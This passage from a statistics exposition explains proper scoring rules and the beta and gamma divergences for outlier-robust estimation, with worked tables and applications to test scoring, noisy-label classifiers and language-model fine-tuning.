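The faulty instrument, with 5% of its readings near 20, shows the effect. For a normal curve with standard deviation 1, the integral of f² is 0.282 wherever the curve is centred. With the curve at 0, the quadratic score gives a reading of 20 a penalty of 0.282 and a reading at the centre a penalty of −0.516, a difference of only 0.80. Moving the curve to 1, the maximum likelihood estimate, would hardly change the penalty for the faulty readings but raise the average penalty for the sound ones from −0.282 to −0.157. The curve with the lowest expected penalty therefore stays at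 0 for practical purposes. The beta score replaces the square with other powers of the density, so the analyst can choose a compromise between the log and quadratic scores.

Waghmare and Ziegel also describe an extension in which the entropy is a function K of an integral. Writing I for ∫ φ(f(x)) dx, the entropy is H(f) = K(I) and the rule is

S(f, y) = K(I) + K′(I) [φ′(f(y)) − ∫ f(x) φ′(f(x)) dx].

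K and φ must be chosen so that H is concave. For example, φ(u) = u² and K(I) = −√I make H minus the length of f, treating the density as a vector. Length is convex, by Minkowski's inequality, so H is concave. Here K′(I) = −1/(2√I), and the formula gives

S(f, y) = −√I − (1/(2√I)) (2f(y) − 2I) = −f(y)/√I.

The spherical score divides the density at the outcome by the length of the whole forecast, so a forecaster gains nothing by exaggerating. Its divergence is the length of g multiplied by 1 minus the cosine of the angle between g and f. Replacing the square with other powers gives the gamma score. An entropy need not depend on the density. Kernel scores such as the CRPS base their entropy on the average distance between two independent draws from the forecast.

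### Why Hellinger distance and total variation fail

Many well-known measures of the difference between distributions belong to another family, the f-divergences. The f in the name stands for an arbitrary convex function, written c here to avoid confusion with the forecast. An f-divergence has the form

D(g, f) = ∫ f(y) c(g(y)/f(y)) dy, with c(1) = 0.

KL divergence has c(x) = x log x, squared Hellinger distance has c(x) = (√x − 1)², and total variation has c(x) = ½|x − 1|. Information theorists value these divergences because processing the data, for example by grouping outcomes or adding noise, never increases them.

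Squared Hellinger distance multiplies out to

∫ (√g − √f)² dy = 2 − 2 ∫ √(g f) dy.

The remaining integral is the average under g of √(f(y)/g(y)), so computing it from data would require the unknown density g at every observation. KL divergence avoids this problem because log(g/f) separates into log g − log f, whereas the square root of a ratio cannot be split into a term in g minus a term in f.

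The mixture check gives a numerical test. Suppose one forecaster always announces a 50% chance of rain and another always announces 90%. The table shows the divergence of the 50% forecast minus that of the 90% forecast, for different true probabilities of rain.

| Divergence | Rain certain | Rain impossible | Average of these two | True chance 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL | 0.588 | −1.609 | −0.511 | −0.511 |
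| Squared distance | 0.480 | −1.120 | −0.320 | −0.320 |
| Squared Hellinger | 0.483 | −0.782 | −0.149 | −0.211 |
| Total variation | 0.400 | −0.400 | 0 | −0.400 |

The last two columns must agree for any divergence that comes from a scoring rule. They agree for KL and squared distance but not for squared Hellinger or total variation, so neither of the latter two can come from a rule that penalises forecasts one day at a time.

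The same is true of every f-divergence except KL. A short argument covers smooth functions c and three or more outcomes. It uses a property that Bec, Le Corre and Garivier (2026), in *On Minimum Divergence for Distribution Reconstruction*, use to recognise divergences of this kind. If a divergence splits, f appears only in a term that is linear in g, so the second derivative with respect to g cannot depend on f. Now move a little probability in g from outcome j to outcome i. The second derivative of the f-divergence in that direction is

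c″(gᵢ/fᵢ)/fᵢ + c″(gⱼ/fⱼ)/fⱼ.

If the probability of another outcome can adjust, fᵢ can vary while fⱼ stays fixed, so c″(gᵢ/fᵢ)/fᵢ must not depend on fᵢ. With x = gᵢ/fᵢ, this expression is x c″(x)/gᵢ, so x c″(x) is a constant λ. Integrating c″(x) = λ/x twice gives c(x) = λx log x plus a linear term. The linear term contributes nothing because g and f both sum to 1, which leaves λ times the KL divergence.

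Jiao, Courtade and colleagues (2014), in *Information Measures*, proved the result for any number of outcomes, including two, without assuming that c is smooth. Earlier proofs needed at least five outcomes at first, then at least three.

### What using them costs

An analyst can still fit a model with Hellinger distance, but she has to estimate g first. With counts, she can use the observed frequencies. With continuous data, the usual choice is a kernel density estimate, which places a small bump on each observation and averages the bumps. She has to choose the width of the bumps and then compute an integral over all possible outcomes for every θ she tries. The method also becomes much less reliable when each observation has many components, because the data are spread too thinly for a good density estimate.

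Hooker and Vidyashankar (2011), in *Bayesian Model Robustness via Disparities*, used this approach for Bayesian inference. They found that it took two to ten times as much computing as the ordinary likelihood, and that the choice of bump width made little difference to their results. Ordinary Bayesian updating can use the posterior from the old data as the prior for the new data, because a log-likelihood is a sum over observations. Hellinger distance is not such a sum, but new data can still be included by recomputing the density estimate and then the posterior from all the data.

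In return, they got estimates that resist outliers and, if the model is correct, are as precise as maximum likelihood in large samples. They conjecture that no measure in their class that adds up over the data can give both properties. If they are right, that is a reason to accept the extra work. The beta and gamma scores add up over the data, and they lose some precision under a correct model in exchange for robustness.

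Another approach, described in *Estimating divergence functionals and the likelihood ratio by convex risk minimization* (2008), avoids density estimation by writing a convex function as the maximum of its tangent lines. An f-divergence is then the largest value, over all functions t, of the average of t under g minus the average under f of a transformed t. An analyst can estimate both averages from samples. The difficult step is now finding the best t, which an analyst fitting a model would have to repeat for each θ.

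### Divergences with the same minimiser

Fitting a model requires only the θ that minimises D. If k is an increasing function, k(D) is lowest at the same θ. k may even depend on g, because g stays fixed while θ varies. A divergence that does not split can therefore have the same best-fitting parameter as one that does.

Bec and colleagues give the square of KL divergence as an example. Its second derivative with respect to g depends on f, so it is not the divergence of any scoring rule, but we can still minimise it using maximum likelihood.

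Total variation between two forecasts of rain, p and q, is |p − q|. A calculation by Jiao and colleagues implies that its square is half the Brier divergence. If we square the total variations used in the table, the differences become 0.24 when rain is certain and −0.56 when it is impossible. Their average is −0.16, which is also the difference when the true chance is 50%. For rain forecasts, total variation therefore fails the splitting condition only because it is not squared, and minimising the expected Brier score also minimises total variation.

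Broniatowski and colleagues studied a more useful case, a family of divergences built from logarithms of integrals. One member is

½ log ∫ f² dy + ½ log ∫ g² dy − log ∫ g f dy.

The last term is the logarithm of an average, so the divergence does not split in the strict sense, but minimising it over f only requires maximising ∫ g f dy divided by √(∫ f² dy). This is the average under g of f(y)/√(∫ f² dx), which is minus the spherical score. The divergence is minus the logarithm of the cosine of the angle between g and f, so it rises and falls with the divergence of the spherical score. The gamma-divergence and the gamma score are related in the same way for other powers.

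Such a transformation can still change how forecasters compare over several occasions, because g then varies. For example, if one forecaster has KL divergences of 0.1 and 0.5 on two days and another has 0.35 on both, the first has the lower average (0.30 against 0.35). Squaring the divergences reverses the ranking, because the averages become 0.13 for the first and 0.1225 for the second.

For some divergences, including total variation with three outcomes, no transformation gives a divergence that matches a proper scoring rule. Take two forecasts for the rainy weekend, (0.4, 0.2, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.3, 0.3). Both have a total variation of 0.2 from the distribution (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) and also from (0.2, 0.4, 0.4). A scoring rule that ranked forecasts in the same order as total variation would give them equal expected penalties under each of these distributions, and therefore under an equal mixture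 of the two. But the mixture is (0.4, 0.3, 0.3), so the second forecast has a total variation of 0 from it and the first has 0.1. Gneiting and Raftery report a general result for densities, proved by Robert Nau in 1985, that no proper scoring rule always ranks forecasts in the same order as total variation or Hellinger distance.

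## The beta-divergence and its score

An analyst who expects only a few bad observations may want a compromise between the efficient log score and the more robust quadratic score. Basu, Harris, Hjort and Jones supplied it in 1998 with a family of divergences indexed by a power a > 0:

D(g, f) = ∫ [ f^(1+a) − (1 + 1/a) g f^a + (1/a) g^(1+a) ] dy.

They named it the density power divergence. Many machine-learning researchers call it the beta-divergence.

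### From the divergence to the score

The divergence splits in the same way as the squared distance, and its score is

S(f, y) = ∫ f(x)^(1+a) dx − (1 + 1/a) f(y)^a.

To show that this beta score is strictly proper, we need D to be positive unless f = g. Fix an outcome y and treat the expression in square brackets as a function of f. Its derivative is (1 + a) f^(a−1) (f − g), which is negative while f is below g and positive once f is above it. The expression is therefore smallest at f = g, where its three terms cancel. (The score is also the separable Bregman score with φ(u) = −u^(1+a)/a.)

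The same rule has several names and scalings. Dawid and colleagues call it the Tsallis score and write it with the exponent γ = a + 1, and their version is the formula above multiplied by a. A change of units, such as from metres to centimetres, multiplies every beta score by the same constant, so it doesn't affect which forecast scores best.

Adding the constant 1/a makes it easier to compare different powers:

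S(f, y) + 1/a = ∫ f^(1+a) dx − f(y)^a + (1 − f(y)^a)/a.

As a approaches 0, the integral and f(y)^a both approach 1 and cancel, while the last term approaches −log f(y). The limit is the log score. At a = 1 the expression becomes 1 − 2f(y) + ∫ f², which for categories is the Brier score. For the rainy weekend, with true probabilities (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and the forecast (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), a = 0.5 gives penalties between those of the log and Brier scores:

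| | Log score (a → 0) | a = 0.5 | Brier score (a = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rainy day | 0.511 | 0.337 | 0.26 |
| One rainy day | 1.204 | 1.018 | 0.86 |
| Two rainy days | 2.303 | 1.712 | 1.26 |
| Divergence D(g, f) | 0.047 | 0.031 | 0.020 |

For categorical outcomes, the penalty on this scale is at most 1 + 1/a, so the worst possible forecast receives a penalty of 2 at a = 1, 3 at a = 0.5 and 11 at a = 0.1.

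### Likelihood equations with weights

To fit a model, the analyst looks for the θ at which the derivative of the average score is zero. Let u_θ(y) be the derivative of log f_θ(y) with respect to θ. Maximum likelihood solves (1/n) Σ u_θ(yᵢ) = 0. The derivative of f^a is a f^a u, so the beta score leads to

(1/n) Σ f_θ(yᵢ)^a u_θ(yᵢ) = ∫ f_θ(x)^a u_θ(x) f_θ(x) dx.

The left side contains the terms of the likelihood equation, each multiplied by the a-th power of the model density at that observation. An observation that is very unlikely under the model gets a weight near zero. The right side is a correction term, equal to the expected value of the left side if the data came from f_θ. Futami, Sato and Sugiyama (2017), in *Variational Inference based on Robust Divergences*, describe the equation this way and note that the correction keeps it unbiased. If the data come from the model with parameter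 θ₀, the two sides agree at θ₀ in the long run, whatever the weights. At a = 0 every weight is 1 and the right side is zero, which leaves the likelihood equation.

For a normal model with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the integral has a closed form:

S(f, y) = (2πσ²)^(−a/2) [ (1 + a)^(−1/2) − (1 + 1/a) exp(−a z²/2) ], where z = (y − μ)/σ.

Relative to an observation at the centre, one at a distance of z standard deviations has weight exp(−a z²/2).

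| Distance from the centre | a = 0.1 | a = 0.5 | a = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 standard deviation | 0.95 | 0.78 | 0.61 |
| 2 | 0.82 | 0.37 | 0.14 |
| 3 | 0.64 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| 5 | 0.29 | 0.002 | 0.000004 |

The correction for μ is zero by symmetry, so the estimated mean is the weighted average Σ wᵢyᵢ / Σ wᵢ. The weights depend on the estimate, so the analyst has to alternate between computing the weights and recomputing the average.

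An analyst fitting the data from the faulty instrument, with 5% of its readings near 20, might set σ = 1 and a = 0.5 and start from the maximum likelihood estimate of 1. The faulty readings are 19 standard deviations from this estimate, so their weights are about 10⁻³⁹ and they have almost no effect. In a large sample, the estimate then moves to 0.33, 0.11, 0.04 and so on towards 0. If the analyst started at 20 instead, the estimate would stay there because the sound readings would have almost no weight. The average score can thus have several local minima, so it is worth trying several starting points and keeping the fit with the lowest score.

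The correction does matter for the variance. Distant observations count for less, so a weighted average of the squared deviations is too small even when the data are perfectly normal. At a = 0.5 it is two-thirds of the true variance. The estimating equation compensates by subtracting a constant from the total weight:

σ² = Σ wᵢ(yᵢ − μ)² / (Σ wᵢ − n a (1 + a)^(−3/2)).

For the mixture of 90% N(0, 1) and 10% N(5, 9), the best normal curve at a = 0.5 is about N(0.03, 1.15), compared with N(0.5, 4.05) under KL. The fitted variance is still somewhat larger than the main component's variance of 1, and the gamma score reduces this bias.

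### Why the integral is indispensable

The score would not be proper without the integral. The remaining term, −f(y)^a, is bounded, easy to compute and gives outliers little weight, but it depends only on the density at the outcome. With more than two outcomes, the log score is essentially the only proper rule that depends only on that density.

At a = 1, dropping the integral removes the sum of squares from the Brier score. A forecaster then gets the best expected score by putting all the probability on the most likely outcome. If the true probabilities are (0.6, 0.4), the best forecast is (1, 0).

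For powers below 1 the distortion is milder. Minimising the expected value of −f(y)^a, subject to the probabilities adding up to 1, gives a forecast proportional to g^(1/(1−a)). The forecaster with true probabilities (0.6, 0.4) should therefore report 0.69 for the first outcome at a = 0.5 and 0.79 at a = 0.7. The forecast still ranks the outcomes correctly, but it is overconfident. Similarly, with continuous data, if an analyst fits a normal curve to perfectly normal data without the integral, the fitted variance is (1 − a) times the true one. At a = 0.5 it is half the true variance, and at a = 1 it is zero, so the curve becomes a spike.

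Leaving out the integral is harmless in one case, a location model, where θ only shifts a density of fixed shape. Dawid and colleagues point out that the integral is then the same for every θ, so omitting it does not change the estimate. This is why the integral played no part in finding the centre of the faulty instrument's readings.

### Computing the integral

With a manageable number of categories, the integral is a sum that a computer can evaluate exactly. The integral also has a closed form for several continuous families. For an exponential distribution with rate λ, it is λ^a/(1 + a). A mixture of normal curves has a closed form at a = 1, because squaring the density gives products of pairs of normal curves, but at fractional powers the analyst generally has to integrate numerically. The analyst can also estimate the integral by simulation, since ∫ f^(1+a) is the average of f(x)^a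 over draws from the model.

In regression and classification, the forecast depends on an input, such as a patient's age or a photograph. Futami and colleagues use the version of the score for this case, which integrates over the possible outcomes separately for each input. If a regression model assumes normal errors with the same variance for every input, these integrals are all equal and only one needs to be calculated.

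The beta-divergence score is hard to compute when outcomes have many components. A test with 30 questions, each marked right or wrong, has about a billion possible answer patterns, and an exact sum would have to cover all of them at every step of the fit. The score also needs a normalised density, so the Hyvärinen score is usually more practical for models whose density is known only up to a constant.

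### An application: people who guess in tests

Itaya and Hayashi (2025), in *Robust Estimation of Item Parameters via Divergence Measures in Item Response Theory*, found a way to avoid the billion patterns. Item response theory models the chance that a person answers a question correctly. They used the simplest version, in which this chance depends on the person's ability minus the question's difficulty. Psychologists and testing organisations estimate the difficulties from people's answers, and people who guess or answer carelessly distort the estimates.

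Given a person's ability, the model treats the answers as independent. Itaya and Hayashi therefore raised the probabilities to the power 1 + a before averaging over abilities, rather than after. The sum over all patterns then becomes a product with one short factor per question, and the average over abilities needs only a 21-point numerical integration. The result is an upper bound on the true integral, so they did not minimise the exact beta score. But their algorithm changes the weighted term to match, so in the equations it finally solves, the correction still equals the model's average of that term. This keeps the estimates free of systematic error when the model is right.

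They tested the method on simulated data with question difficulties between −2 and 2, and repeated each experiment 1,000 times. In one set of experiments, some people guessed on some of the questions, with a 50% chance of being right. The table gives the typical error (root mean square) in the estimated difficulties for 1,000 people and 15 questions. The last column shows the error for an earlier robust method by Hong and Cheng, which gives less weight to people whose answers fit the model badly.

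| Guessing | Maximum likelihood | a = 0.1 | a = 0.3 | a = 0.5 | Hong and Cheng |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.058 | 0.058 | 0.067 | 0.080 | 0.411 |
| 10% of people, on 30% of questions | 0.117 | 0.075 | 0.070 | 0.081 | 0.332 |
| 30% of people, on 50% of questions | 0.441 | 0.269 | 0.133 | 0.106 | 0.096 |

With heavy guessing, a = 0.5 cut the error by three-quarters. When nobody guessed, it reduced accuracy somewhat, while a = 0.1 barely reduced it. Hong and Cheng's method was slightly better in the worst case and far worse in the others. Without guessing, the error at a = 0.5 fell from 0.114 with 500 people to 0.038 with 5,000, about as fast as sampling error should fall. This suggests replacing the exact integral did little harm here.

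Two other results are less encouraging. When people of low ability guessed much more often than others, maximum likelihood had an error of 0.319, which a = 0.1 reduced only to 0.237, and a = 0.5 did worse than a = 0.1. On a longer test, with 45 questions, 1,000 people and no guessing, the error was 0.057 for maximum likelihood and 0.280 for a = 0.5. Itaya and Hayashi attribute this to estimating all the difficulties jointly. The weights probably contribute too, because the probability of a whole answer pattern is a product of 45 factors. Even ordinary patterns therefore differ enormously in probability, and at a = 0.5 a minority of the people can carry most of the weight. The same happens with any outcome that has many components, which is a good reason to use a smaller power for such outcomes.

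### Classifiers and noisy labels

In an image classifier the outcome is one of perhaps ten or a hundred labels, so the sum Σ f(k)^(1+a) costs almost nothing. Yet a well-known robust loss for classifiers leaves it out. Zhang and Sabuncu (2018), in *Generalized Cross Entropy Loss for Training Deep Neural Networks with Noisy Labels*, proposed

L(f, y) = (1 − f(y)^q)/q, with q between 0 and 1.

Here q is the power a. The loss approaches the log score (which machine-learning researchers call cross-entropy) as q approaches 0, and at q = 1 it is 1 − f(y), which is half the mean absolute error. Zhang and Sabuncu wanted a compromise between the two because cross-entropy pushes a network to fit even the wrong labels, while mean absolute error is robust to wrong labels in theory but makes training very slow. On CIFAR-100, a standard set of small photographs in 100 classes, a network trained on clean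 labels with mean absolute error reached at most 38.3% accuracy in 2,000 passes through the data, while cross-entropy reached 39.9% in seven. The difference arises because an untrained network gives each of the 100 classes a probability of about 0.01, so at q = 1 each example has only a hundredth of the weight it has under cross-entropy.

They then corrupted the labels at random and trained networks with q = 0.7, measuring accuracy against the true labels. With 40% noise, accuracy on the ten-class set CIFAR-10 was 87.1%, compared with 81.9% for cross-entropy. On CIFAR-100 it was 61.8%, compared with 48.2%.

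By the argument above, this loss is improper, and at q = 0.7 it turns a true probability of 0.6 into 0.79. This distortion is partly an advantage when label noise is random. Suppose a photograph clearly shows a horse, but 40% of such photographs carry one of the nine wrong labels at random. In the training labels for these photographs, "horse" has probability 0.6 and each of the others about 0.04. A strictly proper rule, robust or not, leads a sufficiently flexible network to output these probabilities, because they are the true distribution of those labels. The uncorrected loss leads it to give "horse" a probability above 0.99, which is much closer to the truth about the photograph. But if a blurred photograph could be either of two animals, with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, the loss makes the network overconfident.

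The weighting is the more likely cause of the gain in accuracy, because both forecasts put "horse" first and so impropriety can't explain it. Zhang and Sabuncu observed that networks trained with cross-entropy learned useful patterns first and memorised the wrong labels later. With q = 0.7, the network's probabilities for wrong labels stayed much lower. The full beta score would have been an informative comparison, since it gives labels the same weights and is also proper, but their baselines were cross-entropy, mean absolute error and a method that models the noise.

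The weighting also relies on the network giving wrong labels a low probability, which fails if the mistakes are systematic. When Zhang and Sabuncu relabelled 40% of trucks as cars, swapped cats and dogs at the same rate and made similar changes to birds and deer, training with their loss gave 76.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 80.1% for cross-entropy. A variant that ignores examples whose label has a probability below 0.5 reached 82.3%. Modelling the noise with the true error rates, which an analyst seldom knows, reached 88.1%.

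*rSDNet* (2026) treats cross-entropy training of classifiers as minimum KL divergence estimation. It replaces KL with a robust divergence to protect the classifiers from wrong labels and deliberately manipulated inputs.

### Language models

Language models predict text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and developers normally train them with the log score. In fine-tuning, developers train a finished model further on examples of good answers. Li, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Log Likelihood*, tested the loss (1 − p^α)/α for fine-tuning, where p is the probability the model gives the correct token. This is Zhang and Sabuncu's formula, again without the sum, but Li and colleagues also tried values of α up to 10.

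The results depended on how well the model's earlier training had covered the subject. In mathematics, a 7-billion-parameter model specialised in the subject gave the training tokens an average probability of 0.81 before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning with α = 1 raised its average score on five benchmarks to 36.5%, against 22.7% with the log score. In medicine, where initial probabilities were around 0.5, the two losses performed about equally. On puzzles that were rare in the models' earlier training, where initial probabilities were around 0.01, one general 7-billion-parameter model solved 35.2% after training with the log score and none after training with α = 1.

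The formula for the weights explains the last result. In Li and colleagues' analysis, the correct token contributes a gradient of size p^α (1 − p), where p is the probability the model gives that token. At p = 0.01 this is 0.99 for the log score but 0.0099 for α = 1, so with α = 1 the model learns almost nothing from the tokens it most needs to learn. A robust score cannot distinguish a bad observation from a new fact, because both have low probability under the current model.

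In mathematics, keeping the log score but dropping every token with a probability below 0.2 worked about as well, with 38.2% for the same model. So the benefit seems to come from ignoring improbable tokens rather than from the shape of the loss. These benchmarks only mark answers right or wrong, so they would not reveal overconfident probabilities. The α = 1 loss has nevertheless been "recently popularized", according to *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words* (2026).

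Restoring the sum over whole sentences would be infeasible, because the number of possible sentences grows exponentially with length. *Continued Training of Continuous Language Flows with Token Identity Squared Supervision* (2026) explains that Shao and colleagues avoided this problem in 2024 by scoring each token separately, given the text before it. The sum then runs only over the vocabulary, which makes the Brier and spherical scores usable for training. *Perturbation is All You Need for Extrapolating Language Models* (2026) includes a strictly proper family of power scores, credited to Selten, in its list of possible training objectives.

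Researchers also use proper scores as rewards in reinforcement learning, which trains a model to make its better-rewarded answers more likely. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) compares five rules, including the log, Brier and spherical scores, as rewards for models that forecast events. Its two "Beta" rules belong to a different family from the beta score described here, one for yes-or-no events.

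*Beyond Sharpening* (2026) applies the quadratic score to reasoning problems. It treats the distribution q of the model's answers to a problem as a forecast of the correct answer a*, and its reward is 2q(a*) − Σ q(a)², the beta score at a = 1 with the sign reversed. The usual target, pass@1, is q(a*), the probability that a single sampled answer is correct. Because it lacks the sum term, pass@1 is highest when the model always gives the answer most likely to be correct, while the quadratic reward is highest when the model gives each answer with a probability equal to its chance of being correct.

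## The gamma-divergence and its score

When 10% of the data came from N(5, 9) and the rest from N(0, 1), the beta score at a = 0.5 gave a fitted variance of 1.15 instead of 1. This bias grows as outliers become more common, and moving the outliers further away does not remove it. The gamma-divergence gives a closely related score that avoids the bias when the outliers are far from the other data.

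Jones, Hjort and colleagues (2000), the four statisticians who proposed the beta-divergence, also studied this competitor in *A comparison of related density-based minimum divergence estimators*. They found that it gives the same estimates as a method Windham had proposed from a different perspective in 1995. In the published version of 2001 they called it the "type 0" divergence. Fujisawa and Eguchi (2008) gave it the name gamma-divergence in *Robust parameter estimation with a small bias against heavy contamination* and showed that it can work well even when outliers are common.

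### From the divergence to the score

For a power a > 0, the gamma-divergence is

D(g, f) = [1/(a(1 + a))] log ∫ g^(1+a) dy − (1/a) log ∫ g f^a dy + [1/(1 + a)] log ∫ f^(1+a) dy.

It contains the same three integrals as the beta-divergence, but takes the logarithm of each. As a approaches 0, it approaches the KL divergence.

The gamma-divergence doesn't split as a scoring rule requires, because the term that involves the data, ∫ g f^a, is inside a logarithm. It therefore fails the mixture check. At a = 1, the divergence of a 50% forecast of rain minus that of a 90% forecast is 0.34 when rain is certain and −1.86 when it is impossible. Passing the check would require the difference at a true chance of 50% to be the average of these, −0.76, but it is −0.25.

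To find the best-fitting θ, an analyst needs only the last two terms. Multiplying them by −a and taking the exponential gives

∫ g f^a dy / (∫ f^(1+a) dy)^(a/(1+a)),

which is largest where the divergence is smallest. It is also an average under g, with no logarithm around it. Its negative is the expected value of the gamma score, also called the pseudospherical score:

S(f, y) = −f(y)^a / (∫ f(x)^(1+a) dx)^(a/(1+a)).

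At a = 1, this is the spherical score. The same two rain forecasts now pass the check, because the differences of 0.29 and −0.60 average to −0.155, which is also the difference when the true chance is 50%.

Hölder's inequality shows that the score is strictly proper. It states that

∫ g f^a dy ≤ (∫ g^(1+a) dy)^(1/(1+a)) (∫ f^(1+a) dy)^(a/(1+a)),

with equality only if f is proportional to g. Dividing both sides by the last factor and changing the sign gives S(f, g) ≥ S(g, g). Two densities that are proportional must be equal, because both integrate to 1.

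Nakagawa and Hashimoto (2018), in *Robust Bayesian inference via γ-divergence*, show that (1 + S)/a approaches the log score as a approaches 0. They also point out that the score is more practical than the logarithmic form because it adds up over observations, so new data only add terms to the total.

### Why the share of outliers drops out

Suppose that a share ε of the data comes from an outlier distribution h and the rest from f₀, the member of the model with parameter θ₀. The integral that involves the data is then

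∫ g f_θ^a dy = (1 − ε) ∫ f₀ f_θ^a dy + ε ∫ h f_θ^a dy.

If the model gives almost no density to the places where outliers occur, the last integral is close to zero. Taking the logarithm of what remains and multiplying by −1/a gives

−(1/a) log(1 − ε) − (1/a) log ∫ f₀ f_θ^a dy.

The first term does not involve θ. The second is exactly the term the divergence would contain without outliers, so the best-fitting parameter is approximately θ₀. This argument does not require ε to be small. In the gamma score, 1 − ε multiplies the expected penalty of every θ, which does not change which θ minimises it.

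Fujisawa and Eguchi express the result as a Pythagorean relation. When the outliers are far away,

D(g, f_θ) ≈ D(g, f₀) + D(f₀, f_θ),

much as the squares on the two short sides of a right-angled triangle add up to the square on the long one. D(g, f₀) may be large, because f₀ describes the outliers badly, but it is the same for every θ. They also proved that, under certain conditions, no other divergence behaves in this way, apart from transformations that leave the minimiser unchanged.

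With the beta score, the same steps give an expected penalty of about

∫ f_θ^(1+a) dy − (1 + 1/a)(1 − ε) ∫ f₀ f_θ^a dy.

Here 1 − ε multiplies only one of the two terms, which changes the balance between them. The beta score in effect fits the model to (1 − ε)f₀, which has the shape of f₀ but an area of only 1 − ε. No density can match that curve because every density has area 1, so the fitted model is lower and wider than f₀.

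### Fitting the spread of a normal distribution

The size of this effect is easy to calculate when the clean data follow N(0, 1), the model is N(0, σ²), and the outliers are so distant that they contribute nothing to the integrals. At a = 1, the two integrals are

∫ f² dy = 1/(2√π σ) and ∫ f₀ f dy = 1/√(2π(1 + σ²)).

Setting the derivative of the expected beta score to zero gives

σ²/(1 + σ²) = ½ (1 − ε)^(−2/3).

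Without outliers, the right side is ½ and σ² = 1. Outliers increase both. For the gamma score, the analyst maximises ∫ f₀ f dy/√(∫ f² dy), whose square is proportional to σ/(1 + σ²). The ratio is therefore largest at σ = 1 for any ε.

| Share of distant outliers | Beta score, a = 0.5 | Beta score, a = 1 | Gamma score, any power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.01 | 1.01 | 1 |
| 10% | 1.08 | 1.16 | 1 |
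| 20% | 1.18 | 1.38 | 1 |
| 30% | 1.34 | 1.73 | 1 |
| 40% | 1.58 | 2.37 | 1 |

At a = 1, the beta estimate no longer exists once outliers make up about 65% of the data, because widening the curve then always improves the score. A smaller power reduces the bias from very distant outliers but also gives more weight to outliers at a moderate distance.

The bias comes from how the beta score corrects the weighted variance. In the estimating equations, both scores use the weights wᵢ introduced with the beta score, and both need a correction because the weighted variance would otherwise be too small. The beta score subtracts n a(1 + a)^(−3/2) from the total weight. This is too much when there are outliers, because n includes them even though they have no weight. Suppose 30 of 100 readings are distant outliers, with a = 1 and σ = 1. The 70 clean readings have a total weight of about 49.5. The right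 amount to subtract is 24.7, but the formula subtracts 35.4, which raises the next estimate of the variance from 1 to 1.75. Further rounds bring it to 1.73.

The equation for the gamma score is

σ² = (1 + a) Σ wᵢ(yᵢ − μ)² / Σ wᵢ.

Outliers with zero weight drop out of both sums, so they do not affect the correction. In *Normalized estimating equation for robust parameter estimation*, Fujisawa studied equations normalised by the total weight in this way. He proved that, under mild conditions, their bias can be close to zero even when the proportion of outliers is not small, and illustrated that unnormalised equations do not have this property.

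If the scale is fixed and only the location is unknown, as with the faulty instrument, the integral does not depend on θ and the two scores give the same estimate. The estimates differ when the analyst must also estimate the scale, or any other parameter that affects the height of the density.

### Estimating the share of outliers

The gamma score gives an estimate of θ₀ but not of ε, the proportion of bad observations, which an analyst may also want to know. Kanamori and Fujisawa (2013), in *Robust Estimation under Heavy Contamination using Enlarged Models*, estimate both with the beta score by replacing the density f_θ with c f_θ, where c is an extra parameter between 0 and 1. The model then has to describe only a share c of the data, so it can match (1 − ε)f₀ exactly when c = 1 − ε and θ = θ₀.

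For a given θ, the best c has a simple formula:

c = [(1/n) Σ f_θ(yᵢ)^a] / ∫ f_θ^(1+a) dx.

The formula for c compares the average of f^a over the data with the average expected if all the data came from the model. For the faulty instrument at a = 1, the observed average is 0.268 and the expected average is 0.282, so c = 0.95 and the estimated share of faults is 5%. If the formula gives a value above 1, the analyst sets c = 1.

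Substituting this c into the beta score leaves a function of θ alone, which increases with the average gamma score. So fitting c f_θ with the beta score gives the same θ as fitting f_θ with the gamma score, unless the constraint c ≤ 1 binds. The gamma score alone cannot estimate c, because multiplying f by a constant leaves the score unchanged. *Generalised Robust Bayes for Joint Inference of Model and Contamination* (2026), which builds a Bayesian version of the method, rules out the pseudospherical score for the same reason.

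Kanamori and Fujisawa drew 50 points from a two-dimensional standard normal distribution and replaced 20% of them with outliers whose coordinates had mean 10 and standard deviation 10. Maximum likelihood gave a centre of (2.70, 1.86) and variances of 39.4 and 20.3. The beta score with the extra parameter and a = 0.1 gave a centre of (0.05, 0.11), variances of 0.91 and 0.85, and an outlier share of 19.8%. The analyst then marks that share of the observations as outliers, choosing those with the lowest density under the fitted model. In a regression example with an expected outlier share of 30%, the estimate was 26.5%.

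They also compared the method with six other regression methods on simulated and real data. Least trimmed squares, which ignores the observations that fit worst, deteriorated under heavy contamination of the real data even though they had given it the true share of outliers. Two other established robust methods did about as well as theirs in most cases, though one was less reliable on a dataset with 32 input variables. Other methods can therefore also handle heavy contamination. The gamma score's advantage is that it applies to any parametric model for which the integral is manageable.

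Outliers still reduce the precision of the gamma estimate. In large samples its variance is proportional to 1/(1 − ε), where ε is the fraction of outliers. With 1,000 readings, 30% of them distant outliers, the estimate is about as precise as if the gamma score had been applied to the 700 clean readings alone.

### Outliers close to the data, and values close to zero

All of this depends on ∫ h f_θ^a being close to zero for θ near θ₀. *Robust and sparse Gaussian graphical modeling under cell-wise contamination* (2018) gives the example of a model N(θ, 1) with outliers from N(α, 1), for which the integral is proportional to exp(−k(α − θ)²), where k depends on the power a. Working out the constant gives k = a/(2(1 + a)). If the outliers are centred four standard deviations from the clean data, the integral at θ₀ is 2% of its value for clean data at a = 1, 7% at a = 0.5 and 48% at a = 0.1. With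 a small power, the outliers must therefore be much further away for the integral to be close to zero.

The mixture of N(0, 1) and N(5, 9) only partly meets the condition, because the outlying component is wide enough that some of its observations fall among the clean ones. At a = 0.5, the best-fitting normal is about N(0.03, 1.08) under the gamma score and N(0.03, 1.15) under the beta score, so the gamma score removes a little under half of the excess variance that the beta score leaves. No method based only on the density can remove much of the rest, because an outlier at 1.5 can't be distinguished from a clean observation at 1.5.

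Describing only part of the data can also lead to a wrong estimate. According to *Unbiased Estimation Equation under f-Separable Bregman Distortion Measures* (2020), a few values very close to zero, such as 0.0001, can give the gamma-divergence a false global minimum when the model is an exponential distribution. Nakagawa and Hashimoto note that Jones and colleagues had already encountered this kind of instability.

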